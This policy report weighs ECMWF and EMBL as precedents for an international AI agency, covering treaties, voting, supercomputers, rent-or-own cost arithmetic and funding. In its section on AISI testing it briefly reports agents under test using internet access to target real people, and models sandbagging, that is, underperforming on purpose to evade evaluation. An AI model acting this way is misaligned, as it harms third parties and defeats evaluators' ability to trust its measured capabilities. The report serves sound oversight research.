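# ECMWF and EMBL as Models for an International AI Agency With Its Own Computers

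## What ECMWF and EMBL are, and why they are compared with an AI agency

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) are scientific organisations that groups of states set up by treaty in the 1970s. ECMWF produces global weather forecasts on its own supercomputer. EMBL does life-science research and, through its European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge (EMBL-EBI), runs public databases that biologists use worldwide. Both have long experience of buying, housing and staffing large computing installations with money from many governments.

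Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed an international agency to test, supervise or build advanced AI, and several would give it large computers of its own. No such agency exists, so anyone designing one has to look elsewhere for precedents. ECMWF and EMBL are among the few treaty bodies whose daily work depends on computing.

### Treaty bodies, EU agencies, laboratories and companies

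An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create by treaty and govern together through a council. It has legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The host country also agrees to certain privileges and immunities, so that it cannot simply take charge of the organisation.

ECMWF and EMBL are treaty bodies outside the EU system, though an EU agency can look similar. An EU agency rests on EU legislation, the EU's institutions can rewrite its mandate, and its membership follows that of the Union. Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom, which stayed in when it left the EU, belong to both ECMWF and EMBL. Türkiye and Serbia belong to ECMWF, and Israel helped to found EMBL. A national laboratory answers to one government, which can redirect or close it in a single budget. A company answers to its owners and can sell shares to pay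 for a data centre and offer whatever salary it takes to hire someone, whereas a treaty body has no shares to sell and its council sets the pay scale.

In return, the states get a staff that is independent of all of them. EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), a reprint of the 1973 treaty, and ECMWF's *Amended Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) both bar officials from seeking or taking instructions from any government, and require members to respect that. An AI agency would badly need the same clause if it examined one member's companies on behalf of all the others.

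### ECMWF

ECMWF's original convention came into force on 1 November 1975. The founders wrote in the preamble that they were pooling money because better medium-range forecasts, covering a few days to about two weeks ahead, needed more resources than one country could normally find. ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 23 Member States, which have votes, and 12 Co-operating States, which pay for access under separate agreements and have no vote. It had 578 staff in 2025, with 305 in Reading in England, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna.

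ECMWF's member states make decisions through its Council. Each state has one vote and sends up to two representatives, one of whom should come from its national weather service. This gives the services that use the forecasts a seat on the body that pays for them. For an AI agency, the nearest equivalent to the weather services would be the AI safety and security institutes that some governments now run, but most governments have none.

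Ordinary decisions require a simple majority. The annual budget, the programme of activities and any costly purchase or lease of property or equipment (such as a supercomputer) need the votes of member states that make up two thirds of the membership and provide two thirds of the contributions. Admitting a new member or moving the headquarters requires a unanimous vote.

The Council appoints a Director-General to run the organisation for up to five years at a time. Florian Pappenberger took over the post in January 2026. The convention also provides for two committees to advise the Council. The Scientific Advisory Committee has twelve scientists, who serve in a personal capacity. The four largest contributors always have a seat on the Finance Committee, and the other members take turns. There are now also committees for policy, technical matters and the Co-operating States. The technical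 committee reviews the accuracy of the forecasts each year.

ECMWF says its high-performance computing facility has a computing power of 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion arithmetic operations per second. Users submit about 900,000 jobs each day, and member states can use a quarter of the capacity for their own work.

The archive holds 1.4 exabytes (1.4 billion gigabytes) of data, including 0.4 exabytes of mirror copies, and grows by 600 terabytes a day. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, has collected a little more than one exabyte in total from the Large Hadron Collider, according to heise online's *Milestone at the Large Hadron Collider*.

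### EMBL

EMBL began as an attempt to do for molecular biology what CERN had done for physics. Ten states signed the founding agreement on CERN's premises on 10 May 1973, and the drafters modelled it on the CERN Convention, according to Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973). The scientists behind the idea wanted to counter the United States' dominance of the field, according to the Portuguese research funder FCT. People in Brussels now make a similar case for a joint European AI laboratory.

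The agreement commits EMBL to work that national institutions could not normally or easily do themselves. EMBL now has 29 member states, with Australia as an associate member. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists Bulgaria and Serbia as candidates, but EMBL has since noted that Serbia's prospect membership expired in June 2026. Its headquarters are in Heidelberg, and it has five more sites in Hamburg, Grenoble, Rome, Barcelona and Hinxton, near Cambridge.

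EMBL counted 1,990 full-time-equivalent personnel in 2025, more than three times as many as ECMWF. Of these, 1,256 were staff members, and most of the rest were postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and trainees. Many of EMBL's personnel work at laboratory benches and have little to do with large computers.

EMBL is governed much like ECMWF, with one vote per state, a Director-General (Anthony Hyman, since March 2026), and scientific and finance committees. The head of its Council can come from a small contributor. Virginijus Šikšnys, a Lithuanian scientist, began a three-year term in the post in 2026, according to EMBL (2026).

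A state that paid more than a third of the contributions could block the budget alone at ECMWF but not at EMBL, where the budget also passes if all the voting states but one are in favour. An AI agency might well have one member far richer in AI than the rest, so its treaty's choice between these rules would decide whether that member could veto the budget each year. EMBL's Council does, however, set the spending ceiling for each multi-year programme by unanimous vote, so every member, including a small one such as Malta, can veto the ceiling.

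EMBL-EBI is the part of EMBL most relevant to a comparison with an AI agency. It has 646 full-time-equivalent personnel and manages more than 30 open data resources covering genes, proteins, chemistry, images and scientific literature. EMBL-EBI's *Highlights 2025* (2026) reports that these resources receive 121 million requests on an average day. The number of internet addresses sending those requests rose sharply in 2025, which the institute attributes to automated requests from AI tools.

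EMBL-EBI has more than 300 petabytes of raw storage capacity, holding about 25 billion files and objects, according to its *ITS Infrastructure*. It keeps copies across three physical locations. EMBL-EBI has also announced that an in-house archive supporting the major databases has passed 100 petabytes.

The two organisations run computers for different reasons, which shape how they run them. ECMWF has to deliver each forecast before it goes out of date. It collects 800 million observations a day and feeds about 60 million of them into its physics-based model, and its operators cannot let research jobs delay the daily run. EMBL-EBI has no such deadline. Its databases must be available at any time, and it must not lose files that laboratories deposited fifteen years ago, but a research group's analysis can wait in a queue overnight without much harm.

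### What people have proposed for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and nine colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor whether states and companies followed them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and widen access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

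Only the Safety Project explicitly requires "significant compute", meaning computing capacity, along with engineers and access to companies' models. The Collaborative might need as much or more if it built its own systems, but the authors think it could contract with existing developers for access. They warn that companies may refuse to share models with the Safety Project if outsiders could copy the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They also warn that the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where their advice would matter most.

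*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing, and the signatory states would require cloud companies to prevent larger training runs everywhere else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations in total. ECMWF's whole facility would take just over a year to perform that many if it ran at its rated speed and did nothing else, although processors built for AI training do this kind of arithmetic far more efficiently. In some versions of the plan, researchers elsewhere could also use a "compute bank" remotely.

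The paper leaves political feasibility aside, but it concedes that the limit would have to fall over time as better algorithms get more out of each operation. The older treaties are hard to change quickly. EMBL's agreement changes only when every member has accepted the change in writing, and ECMWF's amended convention, dated August 2005, did not take effect until 6 June 2010. A number that needs revising every year or two should therefore be set by council decision rather than in the treaty. ECMWF's founders handled a similar problem this way, promising members a "sufficient proportion" of the computing capacity in the convention and leaving the Council to fix the figure.

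*Taking control*, a companion paper by Miotti and Wasil (2023), kept the monopoly and put more weight on safety. The consortium would research ways to control powerful systems, using an isolated network and requiring security clearances. A worldwide cap on compute would mean it did not have to race anyone.

The European proposals are motivated by a different worry, the fear of falling behind. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would bring together leading researchers to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would give them first-rate resources and considerable autonomy. Most of its computing would presumably be used to train and run those models. Pataki and Reddel estimate the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion, far more than ECMWF or EMBL has ever handled.

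The European Commission has adopted the phrase "CERN for AI", though a critic in the Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words* says its initiatives fall far short of a real pan-European research centre. The think tank believes one of them, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could grow into the research hub of such an institution. EMBL was a strategic partner of the 2025 summit that marked the Resource's launch, which is one of the few direct links between the two histories.

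The label "CERN for AI" has been used for several different kinds of project. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count by the Simon Institute of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used it. Some mean an institute that tests models, others a shared pool of European computers, and others a joint effort to build the most advanced systems. The post argues instead for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It contends that a new public laboratory would trail the companies by two or three generations of models unless everyone paused. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours a CERN for AI but concedes that the definition leaves open its goals, member countries, legal status and relation to existing companies. Other work concerns rules more than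 laboratories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty proposals and recommends a conditional safety treaty.

Ho and colleagues, like Hausenloy and colleagues, use CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, as models for a scientific project with shared facilities. Neither paper mentions ECMWF or EMBL. The Centre for Future Generations also put CERN in the title of its proposal. These are slightly odd models for an organisation built around computers. The Large Hadron Collider has no commercial rival and stays useful for decades, whereas a computer loses its lead within a few years, and private firms can buy the same processors, or better ones, sooner. ECMWF and EMBL have had to deal with both problems.

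### Four jobs for the computers

Under the various proposals, an international AI agency would use its processors for one or more of four tasks: testing models, doing safety research, verifying what others train, and training frontier models.

Testing means running a finished model, which is called inference, on large numbers of questions and staged tasks to see what it can do and where it fails. Ho and colleagues point out that evaluators can do useful work through a developer's own interface, on the developer's machines. The case for independent computers is that the developer then cannot watch the test or quietly adjust the model during it. Like ECMWF's forecasts, these tests have deadlines. A company with a release date will not wait three months for the agency's queue to clear, so the agency would need capacity that stands partly idle between models.

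Safety research looks more like the work done at EMBL. Many groups train small models, alter existing ones and study how they work inside, and most of these jobs can wait in a queue. Studying a model's internals requires its weights, but Ho and colleagues think researchers may often manage without the latest and most sensitive models. If they are right, an agency could do respectable work on computers some way short of the largest.

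Verification means checking that a company or a state has not trained an AI system beyond an agreed limit. It probably needs the least computing of the four, since it relies on reports from data centres, records of chip sales and visits by inspectors. Hausenloy and colleagues note that cloud providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. The difficulty is access, and for that the IAEA is a better precedent than ECMWF or EMBL. Weather services and biologists send those two organisations data because they want the results, and they have little reason to hide any of it.

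The task of MAGIC and the European CERN for AI is to train frontier models, the most capable of their day. This is also the task furthest from what ECMWF and EMBL do. A frontier training run is a single job that can occupy many thousands of processors for weeks or months, whereas ECMWF's machine receives hundreds of thousands of jobs a day.

MAGIC, the agency that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, would also be more secretive than ECMWF or EMBL. They want it cut off from the internet, with its scientists' work compartmentalized and prison as a possible penalty for leaks. The ECMWF and EMBL treaties make publication of results the general rule, and in October 2025 ECMWF opened its entire real-time catalogue to everyone. An agency that trained dangerous models could adopt ECMWF's voting rules and EMBL's committees, but it would have to write its own rules on who may see the work.

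## Deciding whether to own computers, rent them or borrow time

An AI agency could install its own machines, pay a cloud company by the hour, or apply for free time on public supercomputers. ECMWF and EMBL-EBI both combine these options. ECMWF runs its daily forecast on its own supercomputer but trained its AI weather model on a neighbouring institution's. EMBL-EBI owns its disks and rents floor space for them.

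### ECMWF's case for dedicated machines

Weather services use much of ECMWF's output within minutes of production. ECMWF says its daily runs generate about 400 terabytes of data, 100 of which go to hundreds of destinations on a strict timetable. In September 2026, ECMWF (2026) explained why this schedule leads it to keep a supercomputer on its own premises. Michael Hawkins, who heads its supercomputer and cloud systems, argued that a time-critical service cannot rely on whatever capacity is free. ECMWF needs guaranteed access, with enough headroom to rerun a failed forecast and still deliver on time. Hawkins added that a dedicated machine keeps an important capability under European governance.

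The deadline is a good reason for ECMWF to have guaranteed capacity, but not necessarily to house the machine itself. The UK's Met Office has equally strict deadlines, and since its last machine change it has bought supercomputing as a service from Microsoft, which runs the equipment. In the first year, critical work had 100% availability and the supercomputer 99.77%, or about 20 hours of downtime, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Office 'supercomputing as a service' one year old*. One good year is a short record beside ECMWF's five decades, but it shows that a supplier can keep a national forecast on time under the right contract. ECMWF's 2025 tender for its next machine also included an off-premises option.

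Any public body, even one without deadlines to meet, could make the governance argument for owning its computers. ECMWF wants its member states to control the production of critical data and to depend less on the largest cloud companies. The importance of this depends on how likely a supplier, or the supplier's government, is to cut off the service or inspect the data. The Met Office keeps its operational data centres in the UK, and Microsoft can offer a version of its cloud with no outside connection. It is harder for a treaty body to find a supplier that all its members trust, because any company will be foreign to most of them.

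ECMWF also has to keep its processors close to its archive, as would any organisation with a large archive, whether or not it had deadlines. GFDRR, a disaster-risk fund managed by the World Bank, lists other advantages of on-site machines, including hardware matched to weather models and strong data security. It weighs these against the cost of buildings, electricity and expert staff, which many weather services struggle to pay.

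ECMWF has a stake in this question. Earlier in 2026, it used the same language of strategic autonomy in *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* to ask governments to invest in its next dedicated machine.

### What ECMWF borrows and shares

ECMWF is willing to use other organisations' computers for work without a daily deadline. Destination Earth, for example, is an EU programme to build "digital twins", detailed simulations of the planet that let users ask what-if questions about extreme weather and climate. ECMWF runs its part on machines from EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy shared supercomputers. EuroHPC had bought eleven by early 2026, and they let ECMWF run its physics-based model at finer resolution than its own operational capacity allows. In 2025 ECMWF also introduced NEXHub, a system that lets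 its scientists run experiments on either its own computers or EuroHPC's.

The European Weather Cloud is a joint venture between ECMWF and EUMETSAT, the intergovernmental organisation that operates Europe's weather satellites. It has more than 150 tenancies, each a separate working space for a group of users. ECMWF's *The European Weather Cloud is now operational* explains that ECMWF's part of the cloud is in the same data centre as its archive, so users can run their programs there instead of downloading the data.

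ECMWF trained AIFS, its machine-learning weather model, on Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer run by the Italian computing consortium Cineca. Leonardo is next door to ECMWF's data centre in Bologna (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*). Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that the full training took about three days on Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI work. They split each copy of the model across four GPUs and used batches of 16 examples, which suggests they used 64 GPUs if each copy handled one example at a time. The finished model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single GPU.

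One such run would use a little over 1,100 node-hours (a node on Leonardo is a unit of four GPUs). EuroHPC gave ECMWF 100,000 node-hours for the year from March 2024, partly to develop a version with finer resolution, according to EuroHPC JU's *AIFS*. A second award of 400,000 node-hours began that October, according to EuroHPC JU's *AIFS-ensemble*. It was for an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather, and it equals about 183 GPUs running continuously for a year. Most of the computing in a project like this goes into larger models and experiments, and the final run of a small model uses little of it.

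Borrowed computer time suits research because a late allocation only delays a project. EuroHPC decides who gets the time, and each award expires on a fixed date. ECMWF runs its operational forecasts, including those from AIFS, on its own machines.

### EMBL-EBI and the weight of data

EMBL-EBI's computing problem is mostly the volume of its data. It owns its storage and servers but has long leased data-centre space from commercial landlords. It gave the contract for 2015 to 2019 to Gyron, according to EMBL. Gyron offered a similar service at a lower price, but switching meant moving the infrastructure without disrupting the databases. Ewan Birney, one of EMBL-EBI's leaders, wrote about the move in "Moving 20 petabytes", which EMBL republished in part. The institute later had equipment worth many millions of pounds at another commercial campus, according to *EMBL-EBI Case Study* (2023), a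 brochure from Kao Data, its landlord there.

Such moves get harder as the archive grows. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second at full capacity would need about nine months to transfer 300 petabytes, roughly the institute's raw storage capacity, and faster processors would not shorten the transfer. Cheap computing elsewhere is therefore worth less than it looks, unless the job needs only a small part of the data.

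If one site fails, many of EMBL-EBI's databases switch automatically to another. Some also keep a backup in a public cloud, according to the institute's *Long-term data preservation*. When EMBL-EBI chose Google as a cloud partner in 2021, it kept the data it hosts in its own data centres, and only copies of selected data could go to Google (Google Cloud, 2021).

EMBL-EBI had tried commercial clouds before that. In 2016 EMBL held a tender and chose UKCloud, Microsoft and Google. UKCloud agreed terms quickly, but Microsoft and Google took much longer because EMBL's legal immunities as a treaty body did not fit their standard contracts. The institute eased worries about data protection by using only public data in the trial. Newhouse and McMenamin (2017), in *EMBL-EBI Hybrid Cloud Pilot*, report that staff copied several in-house systems to the clouds. A program for analysing marine genetic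 data ran poorly when spread over many processors, but the fault lay in the program.

The cloud services appeared to cost more than the institute's own machines. Newhouse and McMenamin did not quite trust the comparison, because many of the in-house figures assumed that the machines were always busy. They also argued that paying a high price for extra capacity briefly can be better than buying cheap capacity and leaving it idle.

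### When owning is cheaper

Their point about idle machines leads to a simple rule. Suppose an agency owns n processors at a yearly cost C, which includes a share of the purchase price along with electricity, staff and the building. A year has 8,760 hours. If the processors are busy for a fraction u of that time, they do 8,760 × n × u processor-hours of work. Renting the same work at a price r per processor-hour would cost 8,760 × n × u × r. Owning is cheaper when C is less than this, or in other words when

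u > C / (8,760 × n × r)

The fraction u is called utilisation. Only work the agency would otherwise have paid for should count towards it, since it is easy to keep a machine busy with jobs nobody needs.

One example is Isambard-AI in Bristol, the UK's most powerful supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs and draws under 5 megawatts, according to Alam and Woods. It cost almost a thousand times as much as its £250,000 security gates, according to *Meet Isambard AI* (2025), or a little under $339 million at the article's exchange rate. Spread over five years, that is about $68 million a year. Electricity at an assumed 25 cents per kilowatt-hour adds at most $11 million a year. With a guess of another $11 million a year for staff, maintenance and the building, C is about $90 million a year.

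Gilham (2024) quoted a rental price of about $100 an hour for eight Nvidia H100 processors on Amazon's cloud, or $12.50 each, and compared them with eight of Isambard-AI's. That was the hourly rate in November 2024, and customers who commit to renting a lot for a year or more usually pay less. An agency buying now would use its own quotes, so the table below also includes some lower prices. It shows how busy the machine would have to be for owning to cost less than renting.

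| Rental price per processor-hour | If the machine lasts five years | If the machine lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 15% | 23% |
| $6 | 31% | 47% |
| $3 | 63% | 94% |
| $2 | 94% | Never |

The rental price and the machine's useful life matter most. At a rental price of $12.50, owning a machine is much cheaper than renting even if it sits idle half the time, but at $2 an agency would have to keep it almost fully busy for five years just to break even. If the agency's work requires the newest chips, the three-year column is the safer guide.

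### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses yearly averages, but an agency's work may all arrive within the same two weeks. Processors rented by the hour may then be unavailable at any price. The agency could reserve processors in advance, but it would pay for them even when they were idle, much as if it owned them.

The secrecy gained by owning a computer is harder to price. Ownership stops the cloud company's staff from looking at the data, but it leaves many other ways in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs its research platform on Amazon's cloud. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which AI models looked for security flaws in a copy of that platform. For less than £150, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary researcher to reach other people's data. AISI had made the mistakes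 in setting up its own environment, and it could have made much the same ones on its own hardware.

A supplier can also refuse service, or its government can order it to. In June 2026 British firms lost access overnight to a frontier model they had begun to build on, because of a decision made in another country. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* treats this as the whole case for sovereign AI, though the university has an interest in that conclusion because it hosts the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Owning processors would not have helped the firms unless they also had another model to run on them.

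A treaty body that rents computers also has to negotiate how the contract treats its immunities. EMBL's talks with Google and Microsoft dragged on over this issue, even though the trial involved only public data. An AI agency with confidential material should expect longer talks, and should settle terms before it urgently needs the machines.

### Applying this to an AI agency

AISI already does much of what an international testing agency would do, and it gets its computing from several places. Besides the Amazon platform, it uses Isambard-AI for everything from daily coding to large training jobs, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026). The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises AISI guaranteed, dedicated computing. The same plan combines public supercomputers, for training and critical work, with rented cloud capacity for sudden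 peaks and for running finished models. None of these arrangements requires AISI to own a supercomputer, but an international agency would have no national machine to use unless a member lent one, and that member could later take it back.

When AISI tests a company's closed model, it sends queries to the developer, which runs the model on machines it owns or rents. AISI needs its own computers mainly for the test software, the records, and the sealed-off spaces in which AI agents carry out tasks. This arrangement costs little, and the weights never have to leave the company. As a trusted tester, AISI also has special access and can have some of the developers' safety filters switched off. The sealed-off spaces need care wherever they are hosted. In July 2026, agents under test used their internet access to target real people and an open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*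 (2026), and AISI has been tightening its controls since.

Unless the developer hands over the model's weights, it can watch the agency's tests no matter how many processors the agency has. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI tried ten ways of detecting this and found that the more effective ones need deeper access than outside testers often get. An agency should therefore settle what access it will have before it orders any hardware. If it gets only the developer's interface, it can rent a modest amount of computing. If it gets the weights, it will need enough secure processors to run the largest models at short notice. It will also need them for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI already uses supercomputer-scale computing to run the largest of these.

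Testing alone would rarely justify buying a large machine. If tests kept the processors busy for 20% of the year, owning would be cheaper than renting only at the highest rental price in the table. But safety research can wait, so it could fill the gaps between tests, just as ECMWF's researchers use the hours between forecasts. If research raised total utilisation to 80% and the machine lasted five years, owning would be cheaper even at a rental price of $3 an hour. The researchers would have to accept that tests could interrupt their jobs at any moment. An agency that did only safety research could start with borrowed time, as ECMWF did for AIFS, and buy machines once it had a steady queue.

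Verification needs so little computing that the formula hardly matters, and the main reason to own computers is secrecy. The agency would hold confidential records about data centres and training runs. Many would concern the cloud companies, so it could not sensibly keep them on those companies' servers. A few secure machines in its own building would be enough for the records. Testing has a milder form of the same problem, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out computers.

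Training frontier models would keep a machine busy enough to justify owning it at most of the prices in the table. Borrowed time would fall far short of a frontier run. The larger of ECMWF's two EuroHPC awards, a generous one for weather research, equals about 12 days on all of Isambard-AI. Renting at the scale needed would often mean depending on companies that build competing models or supply those that do. MAGIC's isolation from the internet would rule out an ordinary cloud service. The consortium would need its own site, even if a contractor ran the machines, and new processors every few years to stay near the frontier.

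## Getting governments and other funders to pay

A supercomputer paid for over five years needs funders who will still be paying in the fifth year. The treaties behind ECMWF and EMBL provide that assurance by obliging member states to contribute every year. Both organisations also take money from outside funders for specified work. At ECMWF this income has grown, and in 2024 two EU programmes brought in more than the contributions of all 35 states combined.

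### How ECMWF bills its members

Under ECMWF's convention, each member state pays in proportion to its national income. Every three years, the Council adopts a scale of contributions by a two-thirds majority, based on each state's average gross national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist. The same majority can temporarily reduce a state's contribution in special circumstances, such as a low income per head.

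The states paid £62.7 million in 2024, according to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024*. A member with 10% of the scale would owe about £6.3 million, or slightly less because the total includes payments by the Co-operating States. Contributions do not depend on use, so a state whose scientists run jobs on the supercomputer every night pays the same as an equally rich state whose scientists rarely use it.

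A state that joins late also makes a one-off payment towards what ECMWF has already spent. The Council sets the amount unanimously and normally deducts it from the other members' bills. An AI agency would benefit from a similar rule, because without one governments could let others pay for the first machine and join once it worked.

Members become liable for the year's contributions when the Council adopts the annual budget. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority both of states and of contributions, counting only states that vote for or against. States that vote against an adopted budget must still pay. The same double majority approves a four-year programme with a spending ceiling, and the Council extends the programme by a year every year. If the Council has not agreed a budget by January, the Director-General can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, and the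 members must cover it. A budget dispute can therefore limit spending, but the supercomputer keeps running.

ECMWF's penalty for not paying is fairly mild. A member loses its vote once its arrears exceed its contributions for the current and previous year combined, which is about £12.5 million for the state that pays 10% of all contributions. Even then, the Council can let it keep the vote. ECMWF seems to have little need for the penalty. At the end of 2024, the states owed it £652,000, about 1% of the year's contributions, and it had earned £343,000 that year in interest on late payments.

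Leaving ECMWF is slow. A government that gave notice in March 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2029. It would also have to keep contributing to any commitments ECMWF had made before that date, and it would lose its claim on the organization's assets.

The convention also provides that if withdrawals raise the remaining states' contributions by a fifth, ECMWF dissolves unless those states vote by the double majority to continue. If the departing states paid a fraction s of an unchanged budget, the others' contributions are multiplied by 1/(1 − s), which reaches 1.2 when s is one sixth, or 16.67%. On the provisional scale annexed to the convention, Germany (21.12%) or France (19.75%) could have triggered the clause by withdrawing alone, while the United Kingdom (16.66%) was just below the threshold.

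### EMBL's five-year settlement

EMBL also shares its costs by national income and revises the scale every three years. It reports that its members paid €161.7 million in ordinary contributions in 2025. Germany paid 20.6%, the United Kingdom 14.6%, France 13.8% and Italy 10.3%, while Montenegro paid €48,000. CERN's largest shares for 2026 are similar, with Germany paying 20.4%.

EMBL's agreement, unlike ECMWF's convention, lets the Council adjust a member's contribution if the scale would make that member pay more than 30% of the total. No EMBL member is near that share now, but an AI agency could easily have one that was. The United States, for example, has nearly 60% of the combined income of the G7 countries. If a G7 agency capped its share at 30%, the other six would pay 70% of the budget instead of about 40%, so their bills would rise by about three quarters. In return, the United States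 would contribute less than the one third that lets a single member block the budget under ECMWF's rule.

The two organisations differ more in how they plan ahead. Every five years, EMBL's staff draft a scientific programme, which the Scientific Advisory Committee reviews and the Council approves. The members also agree a funding plan called the Indicative Scheme, which caps EMBL's spending and sets the minimum time members must take part. The Council can adopt or change either limit only by a unanimous vote. EMBL keeps the programme loose because it expects new methods to appear within the five years.

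The current programme, *Molecules to Ecosystems*, began in 2022, and EMBL plans to launch its successor, which needs its own settlement, in 2027. During the preparations, Director General Edith Heard left in 2025, interim head Peer Bork died in January 2026, and Anthony Hyman took over in March. Because the current settlement covers five years, EMBL did not also have to negotiate a new spending ceiling for 2026 during these changes.

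A fixed ceiling like EMBL's would suit an AI agency less well than ECMWF's adjustable one, because the agency would be buying computers in a fast-moving field. EMBL's current cycle began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An AI agency on the same timetable that needed more processors than its ceiling allowed would have had to wait until 2027 or persuade every member to reopen the deal. ECMWF's Council can raise its ceiling at any time by the double majority, and the rolling programme still lets managers plan several years ahead.

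EMBL requires less notice than ECMWF from a member that wants to leave. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, but not before the end of the minimum period the member has agreed to. Two thirds of EMBL's members can also vote to expel a state that fails to meet its obligations, whereas ECMWF needs all the other members to agree.

Some of the financial clauses are outdated. The 1973 text still expresses EMBL's budget in units of 0.88867088 grammes of fine gold, although EMBL reports its contributions in euros.

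### ECMWF's accounts in 2014 and 2024

ECMWF's income more than tripled in ten years, but the members provided only a small part of the growth. The table compares the 2024 accounts with ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2014*. UK consumer prices rose by about 34% over the period, so the middle column restates the 2014 figures in 2024 prices.

| Income, £ million | 2014 | 2014 in 2024 prices | 2024 |
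|---|---|---|---|
| Member and Co-operating States | 42.0 | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| External funding | 7.7 | 10.3 | 82.3 |
| Sales of forecasts and data | 4.7 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| Internal tax on salaries | 6.8 | 9.1 | 16.6 |
| Other | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Total | 61.3 | 82.1 | 189.2 |

ECMWF charges an internal tax on its employees' salaries and keeps the money. The tax counts as income, but staff costs include the same sum, so it doesn't fund anything extra.

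States' contributions grew by 49% in cash terms but only about 11% after inflation, or roughly 1% a year. Some of that growth may have come from Co-operating States becoming full members, as Serbia did in 2015. External funding grew eightfold in real terms, and the states' share of ECMWF's income fell from 69% in 2014 to 33% in 2024.

Computers accounted for a quarter of spending in 2014 but 14% in 2024, or £23.6 million of £170.0 million. Staff and pensioners accounted for half of spending in 2014, and the share spent on people was still about half in 2024, including pensions, internal tax and externally funded staff. In 2024, staff on the core budget cost £32.8 million before pensions and internal tax, and externally funded work cost £66.7 million.

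ECMWF's computer bill was only about 17% higher in 2024 than in 2014 after inflation, even though it replaced its supercomputer and moved its data centre to Bologna in that time. It could keep improving its machines on a nearly flat budget because each pound bought more computing every few years. An AI agency could do the same, but its computing power would grow only as fast as hardware improved. Frontier companies also spend more each year, so an agency with a flat budget would fall further behind them.

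A treaty body's costs can jump even when its income does not. ECMWF spent £9.0 million on water, gas and electricity in 2023 and £6.7 million in 2024. That £2.3 million fall was more than ten times the £211,000 rise in states' contributions in 2024. Florence Rabier, then Director-General, reported that managers had worked closely with the Council and Finance Committee to cope with volatile prices.

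The Turkish Court of Accounts has audited ECMWF's accounts for 2025, but ECMWF's annual report for that year contains no totals. In 2024, ECMWF sold £12.6 million of forecasts and data, equal to a fifth of what the states paid. That income may well have shrunk since, because its real-time catalogue is now free. An AI agency that planned to fund itself partly by selling its results would face the same conflict between raising money and sharing its work, because the results do the most good when everyone can use them.

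### What the EU buys from ECMWF

Two programmes, Copernicus and Destination Earth, supplied 86% of ECMWF's external funding in 2024. Copernicus is the EU's Earth observation programme. ECMWF runs its climate and atmosphere services, which track things like temperature records, air quality and wildfire smoke. Destination Earth develops digital twins of the planet.

The legal basis for this work took years to establish. The members discussed changes to the convention in 2002 and 2003, and Norway submitted a formal proposal in February 2004, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendments to the Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2006). The amendments, in force since 2010, let ECMWF do work at the request of third parties if the work fits ECMWF's purposes, the Council approves it by the double majority, and the third party pays for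 it.

The amendments also created optional programmes, which cover every member except those that formally opt out. These could let keen governments do more without waiting for reluctant ones, but they brought in only £0.5 million in 2024, compared with £70.7 million from Copernicus and Destination Earth. Most of the extra money for ECMWF's expanded work came from the EU budget.

ECMWF signed its first Copernicus agreement in November 2014, worth €291 million over seven years, or about €42 million a year. At the exchange rate of the time, that yearly amount was more than three quarters of what the states were contributing. A second agreement, from July 2021, runs to the end of 2028.

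ECMWF passes much of this money on to other organisations. In 2025, 319 contractors and subcontractors across Europe worked on the Copernicus services and 105 on Destination Earth. The 2024 accounts show how the money was divided.

| £ million, 2024 | Copernicus | Destination Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Income, including management fee | 40.6 | 30.0 |
| Management fee | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Work contracted out | 23.2 | 18.2 |
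| ECMWF's own staff | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Computing | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Left after direct costs | 4.6 | 2.4 |

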